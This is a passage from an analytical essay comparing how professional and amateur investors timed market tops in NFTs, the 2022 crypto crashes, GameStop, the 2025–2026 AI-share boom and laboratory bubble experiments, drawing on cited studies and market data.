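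To check the forecasts on new data, the researchers fitted their model to the run-ups of 2021 and applied it to those of 2022. They calculated what a trader would have made or lost by spending one ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, on each collection just after its run-up and selling 23 hours later. When the model used only market data, the collections it rated safer made a total profit of 19 ether, and those it rated riskier lost 133. When it also used the information about traders, the profit rose to 50 and the loss to 164. Watching skilled traders therefore improved the forecasts somewhat, but nobody could have bet on the predicted crashes, because there is no practical way to sell a unique token short.

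Barbon and Ranaldo treat everyone in this market as a retail investor, so their results compare better amateurs with worse ones and provide no direct evidence about professionals. They also count a person with several addresses as several traders, which probably blurs the differences between groups. A price that doubles and collapses within two days may have little in common with a boom that lasts for years.

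### The crypto failures of 2022

Professionals had a chance to show better timing in 2022, when bitcoin fell about three-quarters from its peak. In May, TerraUSD, a token designed to stay at one dollar, fell to almost nothing within days. In November, the exchange FTX went bankrupt after a rush of withdrawals.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2023) found in *Crypto shocks and retail losses* that, in the days after each of the two events, addresses with more than 1,000 bitcoin reduced their holdings, while those with less than one bitcoin increased theirs. The researchers conclude that large investors probably cashed out at the expense of small ones before the steepest falls.

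This is weak evidence about foresight. Bitcoin had peaked six months before Terra failed, so large holders who sold in May 2022 had already missed the top and were reacting to news. No group's holdings changed by more than about 2%. Cornelli and colleagues also do not mention removing exchanges' addresses from the data. After a large exchange fails, customers have good reason to move their coins off other exchanges and into their own addresses. The blockchain would then show large addresses shrinking and small ones growing, even if nobody had sold anything.

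Terra's blockchain provides clearer evidence. In *Anatomy of a Run*, Liu, Makarov and Schoar (2023) found that a few large holders of TerraUSD changed their positions on 7 May 2022 and that other large traders, who could watch them on the blockchain, quickly followed. Wealthier and more sophisticated investors got out earlier and lost much less than poorer ones. Liu and colleagues argue that the public ledger may have widened this gap, because some investors were much better at interpreting it. The trading firm Jump Crypto reached a similar conclusion, according to Bloomberg's *Jump Report Shows Big Investors Exited Terra While Retail Bought*, though Jump had been heavily involved in Terra and was not a neutral observer.

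Wealthy investors evidently reacted faster, as they had in Shanghai. But they left only after the trouble started, and Liu and colleagues found that the system was so complex that even insiders struggled to see the risk build up.

Three Arrows Capital, a crypto hedge fund that managed billions of dollars, is the best-known example of a professional investor that did not sell before the 2022 crash. Early that year it put about $200 million into Luna, the token that was supposed to support TerraUSD, and it had borrowed heavily from other crypto firms. Luna became worthless in May, the fund could not repay its lenders as other prices fell, and a court ordered its liquidation in June. Creditors claimed more than $3 billion. One of them, the lending platform Voyager, went bankrupt the following month, so the fund's bad forecast also caused some amateur investors to lose access to their savings.

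A single failure, like the success of Hoare's Bank in 1720, is weak evidence about professionals in general. A fund that quietly sold its bitcoin in November 2021 would have attracted far less attention. But Cornelli and colleagues also note that venture capital firms, which invest in young companies for a living, lost heavily when TerraUSD and FTX failed, so working full-time in the market was not enough to foresee the danger.

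### GameStop in January 2021

GameStop was a struggling chain of video game shops whose shares cost less than $5 in August 2020 and about $19 at the start of 2021, according to the Cato Institute. Hedge funds had bet heavily on its decline, and Fortune (2021) reported that the number of shares sold short was close to the total in existence. Some amateurs on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum, saw an opportunity for a short squeeze. If the price rose enough, short sellers might have to buy shares back to limit their losses, which would push the price up further.

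Members of the forum had discussed the idea for months without much effect. On 11 January 2021 GameStop gave a board seat to Ryan Cohen, an activist investor and large shareholder. Two days later the shares were up 69% by noon, and the news media began to cover the story. The price then rose from $39 to $347 in a week, according to Newsweek. It touched $483 on 28 January, the day several brokers restricted their customers' purchases, partly because heavy trading had increased the collateral they had to provide. By 12 February the price had fallen to $52.40.

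In October 2021 the SEC, the US stock market regulator, published its staff's report on the episode. Almost 900,000 accounts traded GameStop on 27 January, up from about 10,000 a day at the beginning of the month, Michelle Price reported for Reuters. Several hedge funds and other institutions were buying too. Short sellers' purchases helped raise the price, but the staff found these were only a small part of all buying, according to Fox Business' *SEC says GameStop meme stock frenzy fueled by ‘investor sentiment’*. The price stayed high mainly because other investors wanted the shares.

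The best-known loser was Melvin Capital, a hedge fund with a large short position. It needed $2 billion from the investment firm Citadel and about $750 million from another firm, Point72, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC GameStop report backs Gensler push to toughen rules*. Melvin lost 49% in the first quarter of 2021, according to the law firm KJK, and closed in 2022. The SEC's staff believed that hedge funds as a whole were not significantly affected.

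Someone who sold 100 GameStop shares short at $19 received $1,900, and would have needed $34,700 to buy them back at $347. The price then crashed, but it recovered after February and was between $160 and $180 in late May, so buying the shares back at that point would still have cost about nine times the original $1,900.

Senvest, a New York hedge fund, started buying GameStop in September 2020 and made about $700 million. It began to sell after Elon Musk posted about the shares on 26 January 2021, which its managers took as a sign that the excitement could hardly grow further. This is a rare example of professionals profiting by treating public enthusiasm as a signal to sell. They were lucky with the date, though. Had they made the same judgement on 13 January, when the shares jumped 69% in a morning, they would have missed most of their profit.

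### Early and late buyers of GameStop

Nobody has published a full account of which amateurs made money, but *Who participated in the GameStop frenzy?* (Hasso, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses records from a broker with more than 700,000 active customers. These customers made nearly 2 million trades in GameStop between December 2020 and 12 February 2021. The table shows their returns, with positions still open valued at the last day's price.

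| Position in GameStop | Worst tenth did no better than | Median return | Best tenth gained at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought 11 to 12 January | −7.4% | 1.5% | 44.0% |
| Bought 13 to 17 January | −21.5% | 1.8% | 50.3% |
| Bought 18 to 24 January | −12.3% | 3.9% | 128.0% |
| Bought from 25 January | −82.6% | −12.9% | 10.9% |
| Sold short | −50.7% | −1.1% | 16.1% |

Most people who bought before 25 January made money, but surprisingly little. Nine out of ten of these early buyers made 44% or less, while anyone who bought at around $20 on 11 January and sold at $347 would have received about 17 times their money. The early buyers must have sold long before the top, as many small investors in Shanghai had done, and missed nearly all of the rise.

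Late buyers did much worse. Nearly 96% of the broker's GameStop trades took place in late January and early February, so the early buyers were a small minority of the amateurs involved. The typical late buyer lost 12.9% in less than three weeks, and one in ten lost more than 80%.

Some of the late buyers had already owned GameStop shares and sold them before buying again, as Isaac Newton did with South Sea Company shares in 1720. Customers who sold before the peak and later bought again were less likely to end up with a profit, even after allowing for their other characteristics.

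The early buyers were not typical amateurs either. About 72% of those who bought on 11 or 12 January had previously traded some of the most volatile shares on the market, compared with 23% of those who bought from 25 January. Artuschenko, Nemeczek and Weiss found in *Jump on the Hype* that experienced German retail investors also bought GameStop shares, although newspapers often described the buyers as young and inexperienced.

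Experience did not clearly lead to better selling. Customers who had opened their accounts in 2020 or the first days of 2021 were more likely than others to sell between 26 and 29 January, when prices were near their peak. On 28 January, their odds of selling were about 29% higher. The study of younger and older fund managers in the technology boom would suggest the opposite. But the difference is modest, and customers' characteristics explained little of who sold on which day. The records also come from a single broker, whose customers may not resemble other amateurs, and include no institutions for comparison.

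Many of the broker's customers bet against GameStop, especially on 13 January. They were right that the price would eventually fall back, but about 60% of the short sellers lost money. Those who shorted it again later were more likely to profit, because the price was falling by then. Amateurs who recognised the overpricing early therefore faced the same limits to arbitrage as Melvin Capital.

Heavy buying by amateurs at this broker would have worked well as a signal to sell. Purchases and the closing of short positions reached their highest proportion of GameStop trades, 67%, on 27 January, one day before the price peaked. But nobody could have known at the time that the proportion would not go higher the next day. The brokers' restrictions on 28 January may also have helped to end the price rise, as the draft rules on lending may have done in China in 2015.

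## Artificial intelligence shares, 2025 and 2026

Nobody has published complete trading records like those researchers used for Shanghai in 2015 for the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) shares. The available figures come from companies that each see only part of the market. For retail investors, the main sources are Citadel Securities, a trading firm that fills orders from brokers' customers, and Vanda Research, which tracks retail purchases. Several brokers also publish figures on their clients. For hedge funds, the main source is Goldman Sachs, which lends them money and handles their trades.

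The companies publish these figures within days, but each company's data cover only some of the trading, and most of the companies earn more when people trade more. They also tend to publicise records and sudden reversals, so the table shows striking episodes, not a random sample.

| Date | Retail investors | Professionals | What prices did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2025 | Bought a net $4.7 billion | Hedge funds had unusually little in shares that month | S&P 500 fell another 7.7% in three trading days, then reached a record in June |
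| November 2025 | Bought at Schwab, sold elsewhere | Institutions sold a net $43.4 billion | S&P 500 reached new records in 2026 |
| Around 1 April 2026 | Net sellers | Hedge funds had cut borrowing quickly in March | S&P 500 recovered and reached new records |
| Late June to 1 July 2026 | Record buying of shares that had risen most | Hedge funds sold chip shares but still owned a lot | Chip shares fell 21% in July |
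| Last week of July 2026 | Heaviest selling since 2022 | Hedge funds lost money across strategies | S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 reached records by 6 October |
| Week of 5 October 2026 | Bought a net $9.1 billion | Hedge funds began selling AI shares on 8 October | S&P 500 fell 12% and Nasdaq-100 19.8% by 20 November |
| 19 and 20 November 2026 | Near-record buying on Robinhood, then its biggest selling day of the year | Hedge fund borrowing at a five-year low | S&P 500 had its best week since April 2025 |

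In 2026, retail investors' trading looked like a contrarian indicator, because their heaviest buying mostly came before falls and their heaviest selling before recoveries. But anyone who had bet against them in April 2025 would have sold close to the low and missed a long rise.

### Buying the falls of 2025

President Trump announced steep tariffs on 2 April 2025, and the S&P 500 fell 4.8% the next day. JPMorgan estimated that retail investors' net buying that day was the largest in a decade. They bought a few days early, but the index jumped 9.5% on 9 April, when Trump paused most of the tariffs.

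Hedge funds were much more cautious. Goldman's analysts later used April 2025 as a benchmark for very low exposure to shares, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*. Amateurs therefore seem to have done better than hedge funds in this episode, although it tested the ability to spot a bottom, not a top. Buying after a fall works whenever prices recover, but the same habit leads people to keep buying after a real top, as customers of discount brokers did in 2000.

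In Bank of America's October 2025 survey of fund managers, 54% said that AI shares were in a bubble. Yet the managers held an average of only 3.8% of their portfolios in cash that month, and 3.7% in November. These low cash levels are consistent with riding a bubble, but managers who thought AI shares were too expensive could also have stayed fully invested by owning other shares.

Michael Burry, who had bet against subprime mortgages before 2008, disclosed bets against the chip company Nvidia and the software company Palantir in early November 2025. The news and disappointing results from Palantir contributed to the worst day since April for a group of shares popular with amateurs, according to Bloomberg's *Retail Traders Post Worst Day Since April as Tech Rally Stumbles* (2025).

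Scheid (2025) reported for S&P Global that institutions withdrew a net $43.4 billion from US shares in November 2025 as expectations of a fall grew. More than half of the selling came in a single week, when the S&P 500 lost nearly 2%. If the institutions were trying to predict the top, they were almost a year early. The index ended that month at 6,849 and was still about 6.5% higher on 4 December 2026, after the losses of autumn 2026.

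What amateurs did is less clear. Schwab's clients were "buying with two hands" during the November fall, according to Axios' *Retail investors are still outsmarting Wall Street* (2025). But Suzanne McGee reported for Reuters that Bank of America had seen individuals selling, and that Vanda had seen them moving from single companies into broad funds since September. In December, technology went from the sector Schwab's clients bought most to the one they sold most, according to Axios' *Investors reposition for a year of unknowns* (2026).

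JPMorgan estimates that retail investors also earned more in 2025 than funds that track the S&P 500 or the Nasdaq-100. The bank attributes this to their large holdings of technology shares. They chose a good sector in a boom, but that doesn't show they knew when to sell.

### Selling before the rebound of April 2026

Share prices fell after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026 and oil prices surged. Around the start of April, retail investors on Citadel Securities' platform sold more shares and options than they bought, which had happened only 18 times since January 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Sees Retail Exodus Setting Stage for S&P Run* (2026). They also spent a net $275 million on put options between 27 March and 2 April, according to BeInCrypto's *Retail Investors Sold US Stocks for the First Time Since November*. A put option gives its owner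 the right to sell at a fixed price, so it gains value when prices fall.

Scott Rubner, a strategist at Citadel Securities, treated this pessimism as a sign that shares might soon rebound. The S&P 500 soon recovered nearly all of its wartime losses. Because Rubner made his forecast beforehand, it is better evidence for using amateurs as a contrarian indicator than a story told afterwards, but it is only one success. A fair test would count what happened after all 18 occasions and compare the results with how often shares rise anyway.

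### Chip shares in June and July 2026

Retail trading reached record levels in May and June, and much of the buying was in makers of computer chips and memory. Rubner (2026) reported in *After the Reset* that the last week of June and the first week of July were the two strongest on record for retail buying of momentum shares, those that have recently risen most. On 1 July, this buying was nearly 12 times its average over the previous year.

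Chip shares then had their worst month on record, and the Nasdaq index lost 7% in its worst July since 2004 (Becher and Weiss, *Traders on Defense*, 2026). For chip shares, at least, heavy retail buying came just before a steep fall.

Hedge funds sold chip stocks more than any other part of the US market in the four weeks to early July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Hedge funds sold chip stocks for a fourth week*. This is the clearest case in the AI boom of professionals selling before a fall while amateurs bought.

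The funds reduced their exposure only slightly, though. They mostly trimmed shares they already owned and made few new bets on a fall, and their exposure to chip companies was still near a five-year high. A fund that owned $100 million of chip shares and sold $10 million of them before a 21% fall would lose $18.9 million instead of $21 million. A fund that was confident of a crash would have sold far more. On 28 July, three main types of hedge fund each lost more than 0.8%, which had not happened to all three on the same day between the pandemic and the end of 2025.

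Retail investors gave up on chip shares only after most of the fall had happened. In the last week of July, they were on course for their largest week of selling since 2022, according to Citadel Securities' *Positioning Has Normalized. Fundamentals Matter Again*. They mainly sold the chip and memory shares they had bought most eagerly in May and June, so many of them must have bought near the peak and sold well below it.

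Retail investors sold a net $213 million of individual shares on 28 July, their largest daily net sale since the pandemic crash, according to Vanda data reported in *散户投降* (Fan, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Yicai. Four memory companies accounted for 88% of that amount, which was small compared with the $15.7 billion of individual shares that retail investors traded on an average day in 2026. Vanda also found that they were moving money into broader funds, so they were not leaving the market altogether.

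This selling was quite a good sign of a coming recovery. Retail investors were buying again within weeks, according to *High Touch, Rewired* (Esposito, 2026), and the S&P 500 went on to new records. Professional forecasters had trouble with the timing too. On 13 July, two weeks before the heaviest selling, Rubner told clients that the market had largely worked through its excesses.

### Why the July figures disagree

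Schwab's clients, by contrast, bought more shares than they sold in July, according to Axios' *Schwab: Retail investors want AI stocks on the cheap*. Clients of Apex Fintech Solutions, which provides trading systems to hundreds of firms, were net buyers of the falling chip and AI shares that month, according to the company's *Apex Investor Pulse* (2026).

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing monthly figures with weekly ones. Citadel Securities also saw strong buying in early July, and had recorded no days of net retail selling by the 13th. If customers buy $3 billion a week for three weeks and then sell $4 billion in the fourth, the month still shows net buying of $5 billion. A monthly total can therefore hide when customers switched from buying to selling, which is what matters for timing a top.

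Some differences between the two brokers' clients remain even over the whole month. Schwab's clients sold technology shares overall but bought the memory-chip maker Micron, while Apex's clients bought chip shares overall but sold Micron. Different brokers attract different customers, so neither firm's figures can represent all amateurs.

Counting only trades in individual shares also misses bets made through funds. The largest net purchase by Apex's clients was $816.6 million of a fund designed to move three times as much as chip shares each day, which gives buyers about as much exposure as $2.4 billion of ordinary shares. Someone could therefore appear to be selling chip companies while increasing their bet on them.

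These funds can also lose money when the market falls and then fully recovers. If chip shares fall 10% one day and rise 11.1% the next, they return to where they started. A fund that triples each day's change falls 30% and then gains 33.3%, which leaves it about 7% lower. An amateur who bought one in July could have correctly predicted that chip shares would recover and still have lost money.

Citadel Securities first reported that retail sales of technology shares in the last week of July were more than 80% above the previous weekly record, but in August it put the figure at more than 20%. The firm published the first number before the week was over, so late buying may explain part of the difference. Sales set a record by either figure, but the size of the record matters to anyone who wants to use it as a signal.

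### The record of 6 October

Retail buying slowed sharply in September and then returned. Net purchases reached $9.1 billion in the week of 5 October, the most in 15 weeks, including $2.6 billion of chip shares, according to 金融界's *散户杀回AI* (2026), a Chinese report on another of Rubner's notes. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100 both peaked on 6 October, so if that was the top, amateurs were buying heavily that week.

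The buying would still have been hard to use as a signal. Overall retail trading was slightly below normal that week, and retail investors had bought even more in early summer, when the S&P 500 still had further to rise. As a group, they did buy at the top, but they bought only $102.70 of shares for every $100 they sold in the week of the peak, and a great many of them were selling.

Options gave a longer warning. They accounted for about $650 billion of retail trading in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). John Marshall of the research firm Carrick Lane compares the price of call options, which gain value when a share rises, with the price of puts, which gain value when it falls. By this measure, retail investors were more optimistic from mid-August to mid-October than at almost any time in 13 years, according to *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026* (Kawa, 2026). Someone who sold at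 the first sign would have been about seven weeks early, which is quite good by the standards of earlier bubbles. But Marshall's comments in the article came after the fall, so they cannot be scored as a forecast.

Rubner had predicted in early October that small investors would come back, and they did. He also told clients that October was a better time to buy more shares, but the market peaked within days.

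Hedge funds began selling two days after the record. Between 8 and 14 October, they sold about as much stock in Goldman's group of roughly 100 AI companies as they had bought on net since early 2025, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). The timing is much like that of institutions in March 2000.

The funds had not sold everything. A fund that held 100 shares at the start of 2025, bought 20 more and then sold 20 would have reversed all its purchases and still have 100 shares. Hedge funds that pick individual shares lost money on every trading day of the week to 15 October, so they still had a lot at risk. They also seem to have been reacting to news, since US inflation had just come in higher than expected and raised fears of higher interest rates.

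Hedge funds' and amateurs' trades on 8 and 9 October are consistent with hedge funds selling their AI shares to amateurs. The figures don't establish this, because they come from different companies and don't match buyers with sellers.

### November's fall

Hedge funds cut risk in the first week of November at the fastest pace in more than a decade, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*. Retail investors also sold. With less than an hour of trading left on 5 November, Vanda's figures showed that they had sold a net $338 million of individual shares, which would have been the most since March 2020. They then bought more than $100 million in the last ten minutes, and the final figure for net sales was $151 million, according to International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026). That was less than they had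 sold on 28 July, so it was no longer the most since March 2020.

Whether retail investors were net buyers or sellers in November depends on whether Nvidia and Anthropic, an AI company that listed its shares on 19 November, are counted. Without them, retail investors sold a net $1.53 billion of individual shares, the most in any month since 2017, according to 中财网's *散户不愿抄底个股却重仓押注AI概念* (2026), a Chinese report on Vanda's data. But they put billions of dollars into the two companies. They bought about $1.6 billion of Nvidia in three days, according to Hedgeweek's *Retail investors pour $1.6bn into Nvidia despite AI selloff*. Nvidia's shares fell 48% between 6 October and 20 November.

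Most Vanguard clients who manage their own investments stayed out of the Anthropic listing, according to *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026).

The S&P 500 fell 8.6% in the week to 20 November. On Thursday the 19th, customers of the broker Robinhood had their second-largest day of net buying ever. On Friday they had their largest day of net selling of 2026, Kawa reported for Sherwood News, which Robinhood owns. Some of Thursday's buying may have been demand for Anthropic's new shares rather than a judgement about the market. Friday's sales were more clearly a mistake, because the market's strongest week since April 2025 began the following Monday.

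Hedge funds were also at their most cautious that week. Their leverage, the size of their positions relative to their clients' money, had fallen to its lowest level in five years, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff*. Lower leverage isn't always a bet that prices will fall. Suppose a fund with $100 million from clients owns $150 million of shares and has sold another $70 million short. If it closes $30 million on each side, its total positions fall from $220 million to $160 million, but it still owns $80 million more than it has sold short. But Goldman found that this difference had shrunk too, so the funds had become more pessimistic.

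After five weeks of cutting positions, hedge funds also began adding bets that prices would fall. HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Funds Return to Buying U.S. Stocks for the First Time* (2026) reports that their short positions in exchange-traded funds, most of which track an index, had their third-largest weekly increase in a decade. In the week to 26 November, as prices rebounded, the funds became net buyers of US shares for the first time in a month. As of early December, both hedge funds and Robinhood's customers had been at or near their most pessimistic very close to the market's low.

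Hedge funds lost just over 3% on average in the worst week, much less than the market, and about 4% for the month to that point. Their caution came late but still limited their losses. Results varied widely between funds, and Point72, Millennium and Citadel made money in November, according to Hedgeweek's *Point72, Millennium and Citadel post gains amid November market selloff*. Goldman's traders found that institutions other than hedge funds still had relatively large investments in shares on 23 November. If October turns out to have been the top, most professionals will have stayed in the market after it.

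### What later prices would show

The S&P 500 closed at 7,297 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), five points above the figure from 24/7 Wall St. That was about 7% below the October record, though nobody yet knows whether October was the top. Investors still disagreed about whether AI can produce enough profit to justify spending on chips and data centres, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

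If prices fall much further, hedge funds will, on average, have timed this top better than amateurs. They began selling within days after the record, while amateurs were making their largest purchases in months. A further fall would support the view that professionals react faster, as in 2000, but not that they predicted the top, because they sold only after it. It would also be a success for the contrarian indicator. The amateurs who sold on 20 November would seem to have been right to sell, although they sold at a low price.

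If the market instead rises to new records, the October buyers will have been right to buy, or at least to wait. Neither the record retail purchases nor the hedge funds' selling will have signaled a top. Retail investors who sold in November will have sold before a rise, as they did in April and July.

Hedge funds that sold could still do better than if they had held on through a recovery, depending on when they bought back. Suppose the index stood at 100 on 6 October, and a fund sold at 98. If it bought back at 90 in late November, it gained 8 points compared with holding on, whatever the index does next. It would be 7 points worse off if it waited and bought back at 105. Goldman reported modest buying in late November, which suggests that many funds had not yet returned in full.

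Strong gains in other industries could also carry the S&P 500 to a new record while some AI shares never recover. Nvidia would have to rise 92% from its price on 20 November to return to its level of 6 October, while the index would have to rise less than 14%. October would then have been the top for the shares that amateurs bought most eagerly, but not for the market, and a retail investor in a broad index fund would have done much better than one who bought Nvidia in the same week.

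## Laboratory markets with professionals and students

Whether AI shares were overpriced in October 2026 depends on profits that companies have yet to earn. In a laboratory market, researchers decide what an asset will pay, so they know its true value and can measure how far the price is from it. They can also run the same market many times with different people.

### A share with a known value

The standard design comes from Williams, Suchanek and Smith (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*. Participants traded shares with each other over 15 or 30 periods. In a typical version, each share paid a random dividend after each of 15 periods, 24 cents on average, and then became worthless. Everyone knew this, so

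true value = dividends still to come × 24 cents.

A share was therefore worth $3.60 at the start, $3.36 after the first dividend, and 24 cents just before the last. Someone who paid $3 in period 11, with five dividends to come, could expect only $1.20 from holding the share. The purchase made sense only if someone else would later pay more.

Prices still rose above the true value and then crashed in 14 of the 22 markets. According to Carlé, Lahav and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneity of Beliefs and Trade in Experimental Asset Markets*, the price usually starts below the true value and passes it after a few periods. It peaks a few periods later, then plunges and ends close to the true value. Researchers have repeated the experiment so often that *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* covers 33 published articles and 25 working papers.

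Some of the overpricing may come from confusion. Carlé and colleagues note that people find a steadily falling value hard to understand at first. Many later experiments therefore keep the true value constant.

### 412 professionals and 502 students

Nearly all the participants in these experiments have been students. The 1988 study included one market of business people from Tucson, in which prices strayed unusually far from the true value, but one market is weak evidence. *Bubbles and Financial Professionals* (Weitzel, Huber and colleagues, 2020) compared 412 professionals with 502 students across 116 markets.

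The professionals worked in areas such as trading, fund management and private banking. Those in the main experiment were 36 years old on average and had worked in finance for ten years. The students were 22 on average and mostly studied economics or management.

Each market had about eight traders and lasted for 20 periods of two minutes. A share paid a dividend of 1.2 or 1.6 taler, the experiment's currency, in each period. Cash earned 5% interest, and the researchers bought back every share for 28 taler at the end. The average dividend of 1.4 taler is 5% of 28, so

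true value = 1.4 ÷ 0.05 = 28 taler

in every period. At any higher price, a trader could expect to earn more from cash, unless someone else would pay even more for the share.

The researchers varied how much cash traders had. Each trader started with 20 shares worth 28 taler each, or 560 taler in total. In the markets with little cash, each also started with 560 taler in cash and received no more during trading. In others, traders either started with about ten times as much cash as their shares were worth or received new cash during trading until they had that much. The table shows how far the average price was above 28 taler in the median market of each kind. Traders could sell short only in the markets labelled as allowing it.

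| Type of market | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Little cash | 2.8% | 10.5% |
| Growing cash, with short selling | 6.6% | 13.7% |
| Growing cash | 13.3% | 47.8% |
| Plentiful cash | 57.7% | 309.3% |
| Plentiful cash, traders not told who else was in their market | 18.9% | 131.9% |

Overpricing of 57.7% means an average price of about 44 taler, and 309.3% means about 115 taler. The gap between professionals and students was statistically significant in the markets with growing or plentiful cash, but not in those with short selling or little cash.

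Weitzel and colleagues counted a market as a bubble only if its peak, rise and crash were all unusually large compared with those in the markets with little cash. In the main experiment, when cash was growing or plentiful and short selling was not allowed, bubbles formed in 5 of 20 professional markets and 14 of 24 student markets. When there was little cash or short selling was allowed, bubbles formed in none of the 18 professional markets and 1 of the 24 student markets.

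The market's rules also mattered a great deal. When pessimistic students could bet against the price by selling short, overpricing in student markets with growing cash was 13.7%, about the same as in professional markets without short selling.

These medians are imprecise. The markets in the last two rows of the table had the same rules and differed only in what people knew about the other traders, yet the professionals' median in the last row was only a third of that in the row above. Each of these two figures comes from just ten professional markets, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

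Weitzel and colleagues also ran ten markets with plentiful cash in which four professionals traded with four students, and everyone knew about the mix. The median overpricing was 59.7%, almost the same as in the main experiment's professional markets, and four of the ten markets had bubbles. They conclude that professionals can steady prices even when half the traders are students. However, their main results for these markets cover prices and don't show whether the professionals sold to the students before the peak.

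Intelligence does not seem to explain the professionals' advantage. On seven questions with tempting wrong answers, they averaged 5.3 correct and the students 4.7, but this gap did not reappear in tests of 245 other people. The two groups did about equally well at logic puzzles, reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and a number game that rewards planning ahead. Professionals described themselves as more willing to take financial risks, which would more likely raise their bids than lower them. Neither test scores nor attitudes to risk predicted how overpriced a market became.

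Weitzel and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from experience in real markets. They reached this view mostly by ruling out other explanations. The groups also differed in age and in how much money they could win.

Disagreement among traders did help explain the overpricing. All traders forecast the price for the current period and the next two, and shares tended to be more overpriced when these forecasts differed widely. The link was especially strong for professionals in the markets most prone to bubbles. This pattern fits Ofek and Richardson's argument about internet shares, that optimists set the price when pessimists cannot easily bet against it.

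### London traders and newer experiments

Not all financial professionals trade for a living, which Cipriani, De Filippis and colleagues (2020) raise in *Trading by Professional Traders* as a weakness of Weitzel and colleagues' sample. Those participants did, however, regularly make investment or trading decisions at work. For their own experiment, Cipriani and colleagues recruited traders and portfolio managers in the City of London.

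Eight people at a time traded a share whose true value started at about 1,000 units of experimental money and fell by about 100 in each of ten periods. Before trading, each person received a private hint about whether the next dividend would be high or low, and six of the eight hints were correct. The professionals' prices stayed close to the true value and reflected the combined hints better than the students' prices did.

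The researchers contrast the professionals' lack of bubbles with the behaviour of students in earlier studies, but those studies had different rules. In the London markets, half the traders had to pay a fee each period for any shares they kept. This gave people a good reason to trade besides speculation, which may have helped to keep prices sensible.

*Trading by Professional Traders* (Angrisani, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025), a newer version of the study, adds markets in which professionals and students traded together. These had no bubbles either, whereas four of Weitzel and colleagues' ten mixed markets did. Both studies suggest that professionals restrain prices, but their results differ on whether professionals can prevent bubbles altogether.

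The London participants also played a guessing game that resembles the problem of timing a top. Eight people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do so, they all choose zero. But if the other seven players all choose 30, the best answer is about 19, and someone who chooses zero loses. Similarly, a trader who sells as soon as a share is overpriced may judge its value correctly but get out much too early.

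Professionals chose lower numbers than students, partly because they expected their colleagues to reason well. Angrisani and colleagues found that traders who showed more of this strategic thinking also made larger trading profits. But *In the Mind of the Market* (De Martino, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2013) found that thinking about other people's intentions can make people more likely to ride a bubble.

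Some recent experiments replace human traders with AI language models. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that the models do not trade as people do. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), some mixed markets stayed calm, while others had bubbles that formed early, late or repeatedly. These results are of little use for comparing human amateurs with professionals.

### Forecasting the peak

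*Traders' Expectations in Asset Markets* (Haruvy, Lahav and Noussair, 2007) tested whether traders could predict a price peak by asking them to forecast prices throughout a 15-period market. Before the first period, each trader predicted the price in all 15 periods, before the second, the remaining 14, and so on. Each trader therefore made 120 forecasts per market, and earned money for accuracy. Most groups had nine traders and played four markets in a row.

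The forecasts mainly followed past price trends in the current market and in earlier ones. Most people did not expect a downturn in their first market. With experience they learned to expect one, but they usually expected it later than it came.

One reason may be that the peak tended to come earlier each time a group played. Suppose the price peaked in period 10 of the last market. Traders who expect the same again will try to sell in period 9, but their selling may move the peak to period 9 or even 8. Many of them then still sell too late, even though everyone learned from the last crash.

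Repetition also made bubbles smaller, and Williams and colleagues found fewer bubbles among experienced traders. Porter and Smith report in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory* that experience reduced bubbles reliably only when the whole group had shared it. *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles* reports that bubbles can survive repetition. In real markets, groups rarely stay the same for long. Weitzel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which new traders arriving with cash set off strong bubbles, much as newcomers helped to push up Chinese shares in 2015.

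Individual traders misjudged the peak, but Haruvy and colleagues found that when prices were away from the true value, the traders' forecasts helped to predict where prices would go next and when they would peak. An observer who knows that traders usually expect the peak too late can correct for it. This gives some support to the idea of using a crowd's mistakes as a signal, although outside the laboratory nobody has a forecast from every trader in the market.

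Carlé and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that people who forecast higher prices bought more often, and that people with more accurate forecasts earned more. In these markets at least, stated forecasts were a fair guide to how people traded.

An earlier version of *Bubbles and Financial Professionals* (Weitzel, Huber and colleagues, 2018) compared professionals' forecasts with students', which Haruvy and colleagues did not do. The comparison covered the markets with growing or plentiful cash and no short selling. Before the peak, both groups underestimated how fast prices would rise. Depending on how far ahead the forecast looked, prices turned out 5.0% to 14.5% higher than professionals had forecast and 3.5% to 13.8% higher than students had. The difference between the groups could be due to chance.

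After the peak, the professionals' forecasts were within about 2% of the actual price on average, while prices came in 4.8% to 26.7% below the students' forecasts. The students were slow to accept that prices were falling. Like the professionals in the experiment, institutions reacted quickly to the fall of March 2000.

Part of this advantage may have arisen because prices in the professionals' markets were closer to the true value, so they had less far to fall and were easier to predict. The researchers later corrected a minor coding error that may also have affected the figures slightly.

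### Who sold before the peak

In some experiments, a group of traders sold before the top. Smith, Lohrenz and colleagues ran 16 markets of 50 periods with about 20 people in each (*Irrational exuberance and neural crash warning signals during endogenous experimental market bubbles*, 2014). Two or three people per market traded while in a brain scanner. The share's true value was always 14 units, but the price in the median market peaked at 64.30, more than four times as high, and every bubble ended in a crash.

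When the traders are sorted into three groups by earnings, the highest earners began selling about five to ten periods before the peak, while the lowest earners were still buying around the peak.

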